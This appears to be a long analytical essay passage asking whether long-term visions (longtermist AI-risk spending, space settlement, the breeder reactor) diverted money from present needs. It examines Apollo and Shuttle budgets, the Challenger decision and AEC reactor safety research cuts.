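Defenders can reply that the danger may be temporary. If the risk fell to one in a million per century after this one, cutting it by one percentage point now would be worth about a million years. Even a 1% chance of such lasting safety would make that cut worth some 10,000 years. Some hope that settling many planets would bring this safety, although the political scientist Daniel Deudney argues that expansion into space would create new dangers. The reply preserves much of the arithmetic but makes it depend on the most optimistic scenario.

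Even if Thorstad's criticism is right, spending on AI risk could still save more lives per dollar than bednets. If ten billion people live in each century and the risk stays at 10%, Greaves and MacAskill's assumptions about AI give about 0.1 lives per $100, four times as many as bednets. But a fourfold difference is weak evidence when the inputs are guesses. And most of the people who gained would live within the next thousand years, so the case would no longer depend on trillions of years or settled galaxies.

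### Long shots and ignorance

Relying on the best scenario also makes it easier for a tiny chance of a huge payoff to outweigh a certain benefit. Greaves and MacAskill describe a choice between saving a thousand people for certain and taking a one in a trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10¹⁸). The gamble saves a thousand times as many people on average, but whoever takes it will almost certainly let a thousand people die without saving anyone. The founder's pitch to the investor works the same way, because a bigger payoff could always make up for a smaller chance.

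Philosophers use "fanaticism" to mean a willingness to accept any gamble, however unlikely to succeed, if the possible payoff is large enough. Greaves and MacAskill answer that the alternatives may be worse. Anyone who refuses such gambles must, somewhere in a series of them, turn down an enormously larger prize because its probability is very slightly lower. They also deny that the probabilities are so tiny. People wear helmets and seat belts to guard against risks of about one in a million, and Greaves and MacAskill estimate that spending $1 billion on AI safety would have at least a one in 100,000 chance of averting catastrophe.

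This reply is decent for a government but weaker for a private donor. Greaves and MacAskill suppose that $10 billion cuts the risk by one in 100,000. At that rate, a gift of $10,000 cuts it by one in 100 billion. They mistakenly give the figure as one in ten billion, and even at that higher probability they doubt that any everyday precaution is comparable. They name fanaticism among the weakest points in their case.

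Another objection is that we know too little about the distant effects of our actions. Critics imagine longtermists in the Middle Ages, who would have known nothing of the coming scientific revolution and might have tried to improve the future by spreading Christianity, perhaps by force. Today's longtermists, they argue, may be making a mistake that will look just as bad. Greaves and MacAskill reply that people should still act on their best estimate when they are uncertain, and that work to make AI safer is more likely to succeed than to backfire.

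That answers the claim that we know nothing at all, but the size of the benefit remains uncertain. They accept that someone could assume 10¹⁴ future lives, a 0.001% chance of AI catastrophe and a 0.001% reduction in that risk for $1 billion. Spending on AI safety would then save only 0.001 lives per $100, far fewer than bednets would. They call this combination of assumptions unreasonable, but admit that the matter is contentious. Existing research does little to settle it. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) examined 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found a fragmented literature with bold claims that often lacked support. The weakness of this literature does not show that the risk is low, but it makes precise comparisons with bednets hard to trust.

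### Duties to people in need now

Even if money does more good when spent on the far future, we may have no duty to spend it there. A father, for example, may buy medicine for his own child even when the same money would save two strangers. Greaves and MacAskill therefore add a separate argument that when the stakes are very high, people must do something close to what is best, unless it requires a serious wrong such as torture or a very great personal sacrifice. Moving a donation from one charity to another requires neither, so the duty would apply to donors.

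In *Staking Our Future*, Mogensen responds to an earlier version of the paper and rejects the principle that high stakes make our other duties insignificant. He also appeals to the non-identity problem. Policies that change the far future also change which people are born, so people living in a worse future usually cannot complain that we harmed them, because they would not otherwise have existed. A child with malaria today, by contrast, can complain that we failed to help.

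Greaves and MacAskill reply that this objection would rule out too much. Governments clearly ought to act on climate change, even though most of the damage will fall on people who are not yet born and climate policy will affect which people are born. They add that a citizen may have a duty to vote, or to fight in a just war, even though the benefit to any one person is tiny. In a footnote, however, they concede that none of these examples involves giving up a chance to save many identified people. Moving money away from present needs sometimes does, so their reply is least convincing where that would do the most harm.

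### The TESCREAL thesis

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres make a different kind of criticism in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024). They claim that a family of ideologies rooted in twentieth-century eugenics drives the pursuit of AGI. The acronym stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The first four movements look forward to enhanced humans, runaway machine intelligence or a future among the stars. Rationalism here means an online community devoted to better reasoning, many of whose members worry about AI.

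Gebru and Torres argue that these ideas, and the people who hold them, explain why companies are trying to build AGI. They also argue that the ideas are harmful, partly because they treat present people as less important than an imagined utopia. The first claim is historical and the second is moral, and either could be true without the other. Longtermism might be false even if it had never influenced an AI company, and its arithmetic about extinction is no less sound because some earlier futurists were eugenicists.

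James Hughes, a sociologist and transhumanist, and Eli Sennesh sharply criticized an earlier version of the historical claim in 2023, likening it to a conspiracy theory and objecting that it neglected the left-wing tradition of futurism. The label also covers people who want opposite things. When discussing the debate, Bareis and colleagues place Musk, Andreessen and Altman in the longtermist movement alongside Bostrom. But Andreessen lists existential risk among his enemies, while Bostrom's 2003 paper puts reducing it above everything else. Because the theory predicts both a race to build AGI and a campaign to stop it, it does not explain much about either.

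Gebru and Torres can answer that rivals often share a worldview. Andreessen and Bostrom both expect advanced AI to transform human life. People who believe that may want to build it, control it or ban it, but they will not ignore it. Gebru and Torres's thesis therefore explains why AGI became a goal more plausibly than it explains why so much money now goes into it, since an investor who has never read Bostrom can still want a share of the profits.

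## What did visions of life in space do to budgets and flight safety?

The American space programme is a good test of whether visions of life in space bring in money, because its budget rose and fell steeply while the visions hardly changed. Enthusiasts were describing orbiting stations and expeditions to Mars in the early 1950s, before NASA existed, and were still describing them after the last astronauts left the Moon in 1972.

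### Apollo and the race with the Soviet Union

The United States spent $25.8 billion on Project Apollo between 1960 and 1973, or about $309 billion in 2025 dollars, according to The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*, a 2009 Congressional Research Service report, puts the total at $19.4 billion. Much of the gap is probably because the Planetary Society includes $5.2 billion for facilities, salaries and overheads. Spending peaked in 1966, when Apollo took 2.2% of federal outlays. NASA as a whole took about 4.4% that year, compared with 0.36% now, according to Kiplinger's *Why We Think NASA's Budget Is Huge (When It's Really Tiny)*.

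President Kennedy recorded a White House meeting on 21 November 1962 at which NASA's managers discussed whether another $400 million would bring the Moon landing forward by a few months. James Webb, who ran NASA, described the landing as one part of a wider effort to lead in space. Kennedy wanted the landing to be the top priority because the Soviet Union had made space a test of the two political systems. In the *Transcript of Presidential Meeting in the Cabinet Room of the White House*, prepared by Dwayne Day, he tells Webb, "I'm not that interested in space". He adds that the only justification for spending so much so quickly is the hope of beating the Soviets.

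A decision-maker's own statement is usually weak evidence of motive, but this one is better than most because Kennedy made it in private and it contradicted the loftier account he gave in public. But he was trying to win an argument with Webb, so he may have exaggerated his indifference.

Kennedy's actions, however, support what he said. NASA's *A Historic Meeting on Spaceflight* says that he approved some extra money for a large rocket when he took office, but no significant increase for Apollo. He set the goal of a Moon landing only after the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth in April 1961. Ten days after announcing the goal, he suggested to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, that the two countries go together, and he repeated the offer at the United Nations in 1963.

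Logsdon (2019), in *John F. Kennedy and the Race to the Moon*, concludes that Kennedy was not a visionary about exploration and saw space capability as a part of national power. Consistent with this, an official review in November 1963 listed Apollo's main purposes as an achievement ahead of the Soviet Union, technology for other space projects and possibly defence, and scientific data, but did not include settlement.

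Apollo's money came from rivalry between states, even though the race was partly imaginary. The Soviet Union had not committed to a lunar landing while Kennedy was alive, and several advisers warned him that they had no evidence of a Soviet lunar programme. He kept talking about a race in public, which made Apollo easier to defend, and according to Logsdon he wanted the United States to be first whether or not anyone else was competing. *The Dynamics of Prestige Races* therefore distinguishes the pursuit of prestige from ordinary military competition.

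Spaceflight enthusiasts helped decide what the money was spent on because they had a plan ready, though they did not create the budget. Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, recalled the president telling him that he would have chosen a spectacular project on Earth, such as desalinating seawater, if it had been equally convincing. Nobody had such a project ready. NASA had been considering a crewed Moon landing since 1959, so it could answer quickly when Kennedy asked for a space programme that the country could win.

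Public demand explains the spending even less well. Launius (2003), in *Public opinion polls and perceptions of US human spaceflight*, found that throughout the 1960s most Americans did not think Apollo was worth its cost, except in July 1969, the month of the first landing, when 53% thought it was. In a 1970 Harris poll reported by the television station KEYT, only 39% thought the cost of the landing was justified. Gallup has since found that Americans' views of the space programme as a whole have steadily improved, with a record 64% favourable around the landing's fiftieth anniversary, but that is a different question from whether Apollo was worth its cost. Wording also matters a great deal in these polls. In 2003, support for a new Moon programme was 22 points lower when the question mentioned billions of dollars.

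### Money for the Moon and money for the poor

The sociologist Amitai Etzioni attacked the programme in a 1964 book. A review from the time, Kirkus Reviews' *The Moon-Doggle*, lists his objections as mismanaged scientific manpower, economic waste and a misguided pursuit of prestige. He did not oppose all spending on space, and later wrote in *Obama's space* (Etzioni, 2008) that he had argued activity near the Earth would bring many more benefits than journeys further out.

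Etzioni's complaint that Apollo drew scientists away from other work is plausible, because a country cannot train thousands of scientists quickly. But Webb told Kennedy in 1962 that the aerospace industry had more workers than NASA could use. Boeing offered to put 7,000 people on a rocket stage for which NASA had planned 3,900, and the aircraft maker McDonnell was looking for work for engineers who were finishing a fighter. Without Apollo, many of these engineers would probably have worked on weapons or lost their jobs. University scientists had more alternatives, so Etzioni's point is stronger for them.

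The best-known protest came on 15 July 1969, the day before Apollo 11 took off. Ralph Abernathy, Martin Luther King's successor as leader of the Southern Christian Leadership Conference, brought poor Black families and mule-drawn wagons to the Kennedy Space Center. As The Atlanta Journal-Constitution recounts, he asked NASA's new head, Thomas Paine, to let ten families watch the launch, to support the movement against poverty and to put NASA's technical staff to work on hunger. His colleague Hosea Williams said the protesters did not oppose the Moon shot but objected to the country's priorities.

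Paine replied that if not pushing the launch button would solve poverty, he would not push it, and that poverty made Apollo look like "child's play". Smithsonian Magazine's *While NASA Was Landing on the Moon, Many African Americans Sought Economic Justice Instead* takes his words from a newspaper of the time. The reply was convenient for Paine, but it has some merit. Logsdon points out that a Moon landing required neither major technical breakthroughs nor any change in how people behave, and few other public goals are like that. Still, the reply does not fully answer Abernathy, because the government can simply buy food for hungry families.

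According to the historical tables of the US Office of Management and Budget, NASA's yearly spending fell from about $5.9 billion in 1966 to $3.3 billion in 1975. Over the same period, federal spending on education, health, pensions, welfare and veterans rose from about $43 billion to $173 billion. If all the money cut from NASA had gone to these programmes, it would have paid for about 2% of the increase. Most of the increase came from rising prices and from laws that entitled people to benefits such as Social Security and Medicare, which would have applied whatever NASA spent. Nobody has identified a transfer from NASA to these programmes, and one would be hard to find in a budget that was also paying for the Vietnam War.

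Despite these figures, Apollo may still have displaced other spending. Kennedy complained to Webb that other programmes were "starving to death" while NASA asked for billions. As president, he was in a good position to know, but he did not say how much those programmes would otherwise have received.

Apollo's displacement of other work inside NASA is much easier to show. Kennedy told Webb that weather and communications satellites could wait. Brainerd Holmes, the head of human spaceflight, tried to take money for Apollo from other programmes, including space science, but Webb refused. By the second half of the 1960s, Logsdon writes, NASA had no money for major new projects outside Apollo. Apollo took priority because of a deadline in a contest with a rival, so even this displacement is poor evidence of how long-term visions affect budgets.

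### The Mars plan and the space colonies

With the race to the Moon nearly won, NASA's leaders hoped a grander vision could replace it. In February 1969 President Nixon set up a Space Task Group under his vice-president, Spiro Agnew. In September the group proposed a reusable shuttle, a space station and eventually a landing on Mars. Its most ambitious option for a regular programme scheduled the landing for the early 1980s and would have raised NASA's budget to between $8 billion and $10 billion a year by 1980. A slower option left the landing date open.

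The vision had powerful supporters. Agnew had publicly urged a Mars landing that summer and Paine approved, as The Nation's *What Price Moondust?* noted with some alarm. Its opponents included the late president's brother, Senator Edward Kennedy, who wanted to move money from space and Vietnam to needs at home, according to Time's *The Moon and Middle America*.

Nixon declined the Mars plan. In March 1970 he announced that space would have to take its place among other national priorities. NASA's budget soon fell below $3.5 billion a year, and its share of federal spending fell to a quarter of what it had been at Apollo's peak. The White House also cancelled the last three planned Moon landings, although NASA had already built much of the hardware. Nixon approved only one large part of the plan, the shuttle, in 1972.

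Gerard O'Neill, a physicist at Princeton University, received much less funding for a much more expensive plan. In a 1974 article in *Physics Today*, he proposed housing people in huge rotating cylinders in space, built mainly from lunar material. He estimated that a first colony for 10,000 people would cost about $31 billion, roughly the cost of Apollo in comparable dollars. A NASA-sponsored summer study in 1975 put the cost of a colony of that size at about $190 billion, more than fifty times NASA's annual budget at the time. The colonists were to repay the cost by building satellites that would beam solar power to Earth. The plan therefore also addressed a near-term concern, since the United States had just been through an oil crisis.

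NASA funded some summer studies and awarded small research grants. After a 1977 television programme about space colonies, Senator William Proxmire, whose subcommittee oversaw NASA's budget, promised "not a penny for this nutty fantasy". O'Neill founded an institute that year to continue the research with private donations.

His supporters had more influence on law than on budgets. They formed the L5 Society, named after a point in the Moon's orbit where a colony could stay in place, and lobbied against a 1979 United Nations treaty on the use of the Moon's resources. The United States never joined the treaty, but the society was not solely responsible, because companies with an interest in mining also opposed it.

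Comparing these plans with Apollo comes close to a controlled test. The Mars plan had the same agency, many of the same engineers, a more inspiring goal and Apollo's success behind it, but no rival to beat. Logsdon writes that the space exploration plans presidents announced in 1989, 2004 and 2010 also failed to win the political and budgetary support they needed. The comparison is imperfect because years of riots and war had reduced public goodwill, and Mars would have cost more than the Moon. But if visions of life in space were enough to secure large sums, at least one of these plans should have received them.

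Funding for Moon landings has returned with Artemis, the current American programme, but more slowly than it came for Apollo. In *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo*, Dreier (2026) expects Artemis to have cost about $105 billion by its first landing, compared with $290 billion for Apollo, adjusted for inflation.

### The promise of routine flight

The Space Task Group wanted a shuttle to supply its planned space station. After Nixon turned down the station, NASA needed another reason to build the shuttle, and it promised cheap and frequent flights to orbit. This promise was closer to a business forecast than to a long-term vision, since people could check the number of flights and the price. It was still connected to visions of life in space, because any plan for living there, including O'Neill's, depended on cheap launches.

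| | Forecast in the early 1970s | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Flights a year | 40 to 60 | 4.5 on average, 9 at most |
| Cost of a flight (2010 dollars) | About $56 million | About $1.5 billion, including development |

NASA forecast a cost of $10.5 million a flight in 1971 dollars. The cost in the second column is The Space Review's total of $200 billion over forty years divided by the 135 missions the Shuttle flew between 1981 and 2011. The comparison is a little unfair because NASA's forecast left out development costs. NASA later put the cost of a mission without development at about $450 million, still eight times its forecast after adjusting for inflation.

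The low price depended on the high flight rate, because most of the Shuttle's costs were fixed. If the workforce and launch sites cost $3 billion a year however often the Shuttle flew, fifty flights a year would cost $60 million each, but nine would cost over $330 million each. NASA could keep its promised price only by flying more often, so every delay made the programme look worse.

In July 1982, after four test flights, President Reagan declared the Shuttle fully operational and ready to provide routine access to space. Two decades later, Launius called it a research vehicle that was never capable of airline-type operations. NASA planned 24 flights a year by 1990. It managed nine in 1985 and scheduled 15 for 1986.

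### Two explanations of the Challenger decision

The Shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Rubber rings called O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of its solid-fuel boosters, and hot gas escaped through it. The morning was unusually cold, and cold rubber is slow to spring back into shape.

Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had warned NASA of this in a conference call the night before. They recommended not launching if the O-rings were colder than 53 degrees Fahrenheit, the lowest temperature on any previous flight. NASA managers challenged the recommendation. Thiokol's managers then talked among themselves, overruled their engineers and approved the launch.

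The presidential commission on the accident, chaired by former secretary of state William Rogers, published its report in June 1986. It concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position at the urging of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, to accommodate a major customer. It connected the pressure on the whole programme to the promise of routine and economical flight. To fly more often, NASA had compressed astronauts' training and taken parts from one orbiter to repair another, and its staff had less time for non-urgent problems. The commission found no evidence that the White House had pressed for a launch on the day of the accident.

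The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, asked people at NASA how likely a flight was to end in disaster. Working engineers said around one in 100, while managers said one in 100,000. At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for over 270 years and expected to lose only one. It eventually lost two in 135 flights. Feynman suggested that the managers might have exaggerated the Shuttle's safety to reassure the government and keep NASA's funding. If so, the promise that won NASA its budget also led managers to understate a risk that people needed to know in order to fly safely.

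The sociologist Diane Vaughan gave a different explanation in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), after years of studying the commission's documents and interviewing participants. She rejected the idea that managers had knowingly risked lives to keep to a schedule. They had already postponed the flight several times, including the day before, and anyone coldly comparing the outcomes would have seen that losing a Shuttle was far worse than another day's delay.

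Vaughan traced the decision to launch back through years of engineering reviews. Engineers first found a damaged O-ring after the second Shuttle flight, in 1981. They analysed the damage, decided that the joint had enough safety margin and allowed the next flight. When similar damage appeared later, they could point to that decision, and each time a little more damage seemed acceptable. Vaughan called this "the normalization of deviance". On the night before the launch, the engineers who were worried about the cold lacked the kind of data that everyone in the group, themselves included, expected as proof. Managers approved the launch, believing they were applying the usual standards.

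The two accounts differ less about the promise of routine flight than they seem to. The commission describes a flight schedule that put pressure on particular people at particular moments. Vaughan argues that the political bargains NASA made to get the Shuttle had turned schedule pressure into an ordinary part of the job, so nobody had to feel it as a choice between safety and speed. Her account better explains why experienced people did not see the danger, but it also makes the influence of the promise harder to prove, because it contains no moment when someone chose that promise over safety.

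The loss of the Shuttle *Columbia* in 2003 supports Vaughan. NASA was flying only about five times a year, yet its managers had again come to accept a recurring fault, this time insulating foam that broke off and hit the vehicle. The mistake could therefore happen without a promise of fifty flights a year. Managers still faced schedule pressure, though, because they were trying to meet a deadline for the International Space Station. Logsdon quotes the accident investigation board's description of NASA as "an organization straining to do too much with too little".

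The Rogers Commission also found that NASA had cut its safety and quality staff at Marshall and at headquarters, and that nobody had invited a safety representative to the call about the cold. The cuts look like displacement, but NASA's whole workforce shrank after Apollo, so the safety offices might have shrunk without the Shuttle too. The promise mattered because NASA planned to fly more often with fewer people checking. If NASA had described the Shuttle as an experimental vehicle that would fly a few times a year, it could have stopped to redesign the joint with much less damage to its reputation, but it might never have received the money to build the Shuttle.

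### Would settling space make humanity safer?

Supporters of space settlement often argue that any such drawbacks are small compared with the reduction in existential risk, since people on other planets could survive a disaster on Earth. Daniel Deudney argues in *Dark Skies* (2020) that expansion into space is more likely to increase that risk. He starts with rocket technology, which carries astronauts but can also carry nuclear warheads between continents in about half an hour. He considers this the most important effect of the space age.

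Deudney expects further expansion to follow the same pattern. A government that can deflect asteroids away from the Earth could also use them as weapons against it, and large impacts are so rare that this weapon could be more dangerous than the asteroids themselves. Settlements would develop their own interests, and eventually perhaps their own biology, with no common government to stop them fighting or to enforce bans on dangerous technologies. He would therefore keep satellites and space science, strengthen arms control and postpone settlement for a long time.

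The best reply is that independent settlements protect against so many disasters that they could be worth considerable danger. Suppose each planet has a 10% chance per century of a disaster that kills everyone on it. With two self-sufficient planets and unrelated disasters, the chance of losing both in the same century is 1%. Settlement would then reduce the risk of extinction unless it created more than about a 9% chance per century of something that killed both populations, such as a war between them.

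The reply is sound for plagues and asteroids but weaker for wars and hostile machines, which could spread from one planet to the other. It also applies only once a settlement can survive without supplies from Earth, which could take centuries, while the ability to move asteroids may come much sooner. In the meantime, people would face Deudney's dangers without a refuge. Those who care most about the distant future have little reason to hurry, because by Bostrom's calculation of astronomical waste, even a delay of several centuries is worth accepting for a tiny improvement in the chance of survival.

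## Did the breeder reactor draw money from nuclear safety?

In the late 1960s Milton Shaw ran the reactor development division of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the US federal agency that both promoted and regulated nuclear power. He divided a tight research budget between the breeder reactor, which was meant to supply energy for centuries, and the safety of reactors that companies were already building. Signs that a long-term project drew money from present needs are easier to look for here than in the space programme, because Shaw could rarely give more to one without giving less to the other.

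### Fuel for centuries

Reactors release energy by splitting atoms. The ordinary kind is called a light-water reactor because plain water cools it. Its chain reaction depends on uranium-235, which makes up only 0.7% of natural uranium. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, most of which goes unused.

A breeder reactor turns uranium-238 into fuel. *Containing the Atom* (Walker, 1992), a history of American nuclear regulation, describes a core of uranium-235 or plutonium inside a blanket of uranium-238. Each atom that splits releases two or three neutrons. One has to split another atom to keep the reaction going. Others can enter uranium-238 atoms, which then decay into plutonium-239, a usable fuel. If more than one plutonium atom forms for each fuel atom used up, the reactor makes more fuel than it consumes.

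Ordinary reactors get energy from less than 1% of the uranium that miners dig up. If breeders could use half of it, a thirty-year supply would last more than 1,500 years. The drawback is that water slows the neutrons too much for efficient breeding of plutonium, so most designs use liquid sodium as the coolant, and sodium reacts strongly with water. Two early American breeders partly melted, in 1955 and 1966, as Rofer (2015), a chemist who worked in the reactor division at Los Alamos, recounts in *Why did the US abandon a lead in reactor design?*

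American officials expected electricity demand to keep growing and uranium-235 to run short. Six other countries followed the United States in setting up breeder programmes. According to *It's time to give up on breeder reactors*, the main motive in all of them was the hope of solving the long-term energy problem. Shaw said in 1968 that breeding could "satisfy the energy needs of mankind for a very long time".

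### "Too cheap to meter"

The best-known promise about nuclear power came earlier, in September 1954, when Lewis Strauss, then chairman of the AEC, told a meeting of science writers that their children would enjoy electricity "too cheap to meter". In the same sentence, quoted in *Too Cheap to Meter* on the pro-nuclear blog Atomic Insights, he predicted an end to great famines and much longer lives.

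The phrase embarrassed the industry for decades. In 2003 Donald Hintz, chairman of the Nuclear Energy Institute, a trade body, argued that Strauss had been talking about fusion, which joins atoms instead of splitting them. Wellock, who wrote *Too Cheap to Meter* as historian of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, thinks Strauss was probably predicting cheap power from fission in the foreseeable future, but was speaking for himself. Strauss had told his audience that a serious government body should not make predictions. James Ramey, a former commissioner, said nobody took the remark very seriously.

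The phrase is therefore weak evidence of what the AEC believed. Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the commission while Shaw was dividing the money, left better evidence in a 1971 book with William Corliss. They wrote that nuclear power would soon be cheap and abundant enough to greatly speed up the development of poor countries.

### Reactors ahead of their safety tests

In 1963 a New Jersey utility announced a 515-megawatt nuclear plant because it was cheaper than coal or any other option. Within two years, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *The Shaw Effect*, General Electric and Westinghouse were designing plants about twice that size.

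A reactor keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, because the fragments of split atoms are radioactive. If a pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, this heat can melt the fuel. Engineers had counted on a strong building around the reactor to contain a meltdown, but by 1966 the AEC realised that a melted core might break out of it. Safety now depended on the emergency core cooling system, which is supposed to flood the core with water before the fuel melts. Nobody had tested such a system under major accident conditions.

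The AEC was building a small reactor in Idaho for the Loss-of-Fluid Test, or LOFT, in which engineers would deliberately break a coolant pipe. Work began in October 1964, and the planners expected to run the test in the winter of 1968. By early 1970 Shaw's division expected the main experiments no sooner than late 1974. Meanwhile utilities kept applying to build and run reactors, and by 1971 the AEC was reviewing more than fifty applications.

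### How Shaw divided the money

The AEC spent more than $30 million a year on light-water safety research in the mid-1960s and about $23 million a year between 1968 and 1971, according to Walker. Breeder safety received $5.2 million in the 1969 fiscal year and $7 million in 1970. Shaw knew that important questions about light-water reactors were still open, but he cut that research so that the breeder programme could go ahead, and the commissioners supported him. The money went to making the breeder, a future reactor, safe, so he was prioritising its safety over that of light-water reactors.

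General budget cuts also played a part. The Vietnam War and President Johnson's social programmes were expensive, and the Bureau of the Budget was looking for savings. Its officials asked the AEC why safety research should cost more when the agency was licensing reactors it had already judged safe. They refused the large increase the AEC wanted but did not insist on a cut.

The Bureau's refusal explains why spending on light-water safety did not rise, but not why it fell. In 1970 light-water and breeder safety together cost about $30 million, close to what light-water safety alone had received a few years earlier. On these rough figures, the breeder accounts for most of the fall in light-water safety spending. Because of inflation, the amount of research fell by more than the spending did.

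That does not show how much money the breeder took from light-water safety, because the AEC also used the breeder to defend the safety budget. It told the Bureau that light-water research would soon become cheaper and that advanced reactors would bring almost unlimited low-cost energy. Without that argument, the Bureau might have given less. With no breeder to pay for in 1970, light-water safety could have gained up to $7 million if the total had stayed at $30 million, but only $2 million if the Bureau had cut the total to $25 million.

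Even $7 million would have been far too little by the AEC's later estimate. In 1971, after some tests went badly, Seaborg asked for emergency funds and the budget office offered $2 million. George Kavanagh, Shaw's superior, thought the agency needed another $30 million or $40 million. The breeder's safety budget would have covered less than a quarter of that. The AEC could have found more in the budget for developing the breeder itself, but Chet Holifield, a leader of the congressional committee overseeing the agency, called the breeder its "highest priority civilian program".

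### Who else could have paid?

The AEC, the congressional committee and the Bureau of the Budget all wanted the nuclear industry to pay for more of the research, which gave the government a reason to hold back its own money. Reactor manufacturers were already paying for some and refused to take on much more. They considered their designs safe enough and thought the AEC should pay to answer the questions it had raised. According to Idaho National Laboratory, they were also selling some reactors at a loss to win customers, which is unlikely to have made them more willing to fund research.

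Shaw also had views on safety that were unrelated to the breeder. He had worked for Admiral Hyman Rickover, who built the Navy's nuclear fleet, and he believed in preventing accidents with excellent parts and reliable backup systems. He thought it was a waste of money to study each moment of an accident that would never happen. He might have cut some of the research even if he hadn't needed the money for anything else. Rofer, who is very critical of Shaw, likewise attributes the cuts to a belief that the work was unnecessary or that industry could do it.

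The delays to LOFT are the most famous part of the story, but they are poor evidence that the breeder drew money from safety. Some people in Idaho suspected Shaw of taking LOFT's money for the breeder, yet Walker found that LOFT's funding gradually rose. The project was late largely because its designers had to change the fuel cladding and then the purpose of the experiment, because the AEC thought the contractor, Phillips Petroleum, was managing it badly, and because Shaw insisted on parts of very high quality. The scientists in Idaho did not see why a short experiment in a remote desert, designed to end in an accident, had to meet standards meant to protect submarine crews. Construction stopped from May 1968 to October 1970.

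The smaller research projects suffered more clearly from the lack of money. The AEC suspended or ended several of them, and its contractor in Idaho laid off researchers. In early 1971 eight of the twelve people working on tests in support of LOFT were about to lose their jobs, just as their results were causing alarm.

### The failed tests and the hearings of 1972

In November and December 1970 the Idaho researchers tested emergency cooling on a model with an electrically heated core nine inches long. Steam pressure kept the emergency water away from the core, and about 90% of the water flowed out through the broken pipe. The model had only one cooling loop, while commercial reactors had two to four, so a real system might still have worked, but the test showed that engineers could not trust the calculations they had used to predict that it would.

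Researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee also found that the metal tubes around the fuel could swell enough to block the cooling water, and could turn brittle at lower temperatures than manufacturers claimed. The AEC stopped paying for these experiments in June 1971, soon after the results began to appear. William Cottrell, who directed safety research at Oak Ridge, protested that "no one really knows what will happen in a reactor core" in such an accident. His letter appears in *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission on Nuclear Reactor Safety*, an account from the time of the dispute.

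The AEC tried to keep the Idaho results to itself until the *Washington Post* reported them in May 1971. A few weeks later it issued interim rules on emergency cooling, before its own experts had finished their review. Walker concludes that it hurried mainly for political reasons. Utilities were short of generating capacity and wanted their licences. President Nixon had also just called the breeder the country's best hope for clean and economical energy, and doubts about reactor safety threatened his plan. He liked the breeder partly because he needed Holifield's help with reorganising the government. In this episode the breeder affected what officials were willing to tell the public, as well as how they spent money.

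The Union of Concerned Scientists, founded at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1969, objected that the interim rules allowed the fuel cladding to reach 2,300 degrees Fahrenheit. In December 1971 a licensing board refused to rely on the rules and said it had too little information to license the Indian Point II reactor in New York. The AEC held public hearings on emergency cooling on and off from January 1972 until July 1973.

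Daniel Ford, a young economist who helped organise the scientists' case, testified in August 1972. He said his group was surprised to find that researchers at Oak Ridge and in Idaho largely shared its doubts. Those researchers did not always feel free to say so. According to Idaho National Laboratory, the journalist Robert Gillette reported in *Science* that year that scientists in Idaho had met him secretly at night on a back street and driven him to one of their homes. In December 1973 the AEC announced stricter rules, which lowered the limit to 2,200 degrees.

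### Why did Alvin Weinberg lose his job?

Alvin Weinberg, the director of Oak Ridge, was the most prominent person to lose his post during the dispute. Union Carbide, which ran the laboratory for the AEC, dismissed him in 1972, and he formally resigned in December 1973 after a year's leave. According to the National Academy of Engineering's *Memorial Tributes* (2008), his views on nuclear energy, especially his growing concern about reactor safety, had put him at odds with the AEC.

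Weinberg also believed in the long-term vision of the breeder reactor. In a passage of his memoir reproduced by Energy from Thorium (2022), a site that promotes the type of reactor he favoured, he recalls feeling that the breeder "had to be central". He wanted one that used thorium and molten salt, a design he considered safer than Shaw's. In an interview published by Oak Ridge National Laboratory, he described Shaw as single-mindedly committed to building a sodium-cooled breeder at Clinch River in Tennessee. The two men therefore disagreed about technology as well as safety, so safety alone cannot explain Weinberg's dismissal. Their disagreement also suggests that people could believe in the breeder without neglecting light-water research.

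Weinberg's laboratory was not united behind him either. His deputy and the manager of Oak Ridge's work on the sodium-cooled design set out the case for breeders in *Physics Today* in May 1972 (Culler and Harms, 1972).

In 1973 the AEC's new head, Dixy Lee Ray, took safety research away from Shaw and gave it its own division, and Shaw left the agency. Less than two years later, Congress broke up the AEC and made the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission responsible for regulating reactors.

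Rofer argues that continuing the research might have prevented the meltdowns at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Fukushima in 2011, which both involved a loss of coolant. That seems too strong. At Three Mile Island, the emergency cooling came on, but the operators misread what was happening and cut it back. At Fukushima, a tsunami knocked out the power that the cooling systems needed. More research on melting cores might have led to better training and designs, but the tests Shaw delayed were mostly about breaks in large pipes.

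### What became of the breeder

The United States abandoned the Clinch River reactor in 1983 before finishing it. *Fast reactor development in the United States*, by Cochran, Feiveson and von Hippel, gives safety a minor role in the decision. It puts more weight on the fear that plutonium would spread nuclear weapons, and on a growing belief that breeders would not be needed or competitive with light-water reactors for decades, if ever.

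The predicted uranium shortage did not happen, because prospectors found more uranium and utilities built far fewer reactors than the AEC had expected. The mistake was understandable in the early 1960s, when known reserves were small and demand for electricity was rising fast. The AEC had less excuse for treating the forecast as urgent enough to justify cutting research on reactors that would be running within a few years.

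Other countries did not commercialize breeder reactors either. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *History and status of fast breeder reactor programs worldwide* (2010) estimates that the United States, Japan, Russia, Britain, India and France had together spent more than $50 billion on breeders. The panel attributes the failure to high costs, unreliability, safety problems and the risk that plutonium would be used for weapons.

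Some governments nevertheless had better reasons than the United States to continue developing breeders. France has little oil, gas or coal and depends heavily on nuclear power. India has little uranium but a lot of thorium, which breeders can turn into fuel, and for decades after its 1974 nuclear test most countries would not sell it reactor fuel. China expected to build many reactors and did not want to depend on imported uranium. Russia already had long experience running a large sodium-cooled reactor. Such reactors can also consume plutonium, and the World Nuclear Association's *Fast Neutron Reactors* notes that Britain seriously considered one to use up its stockpile.

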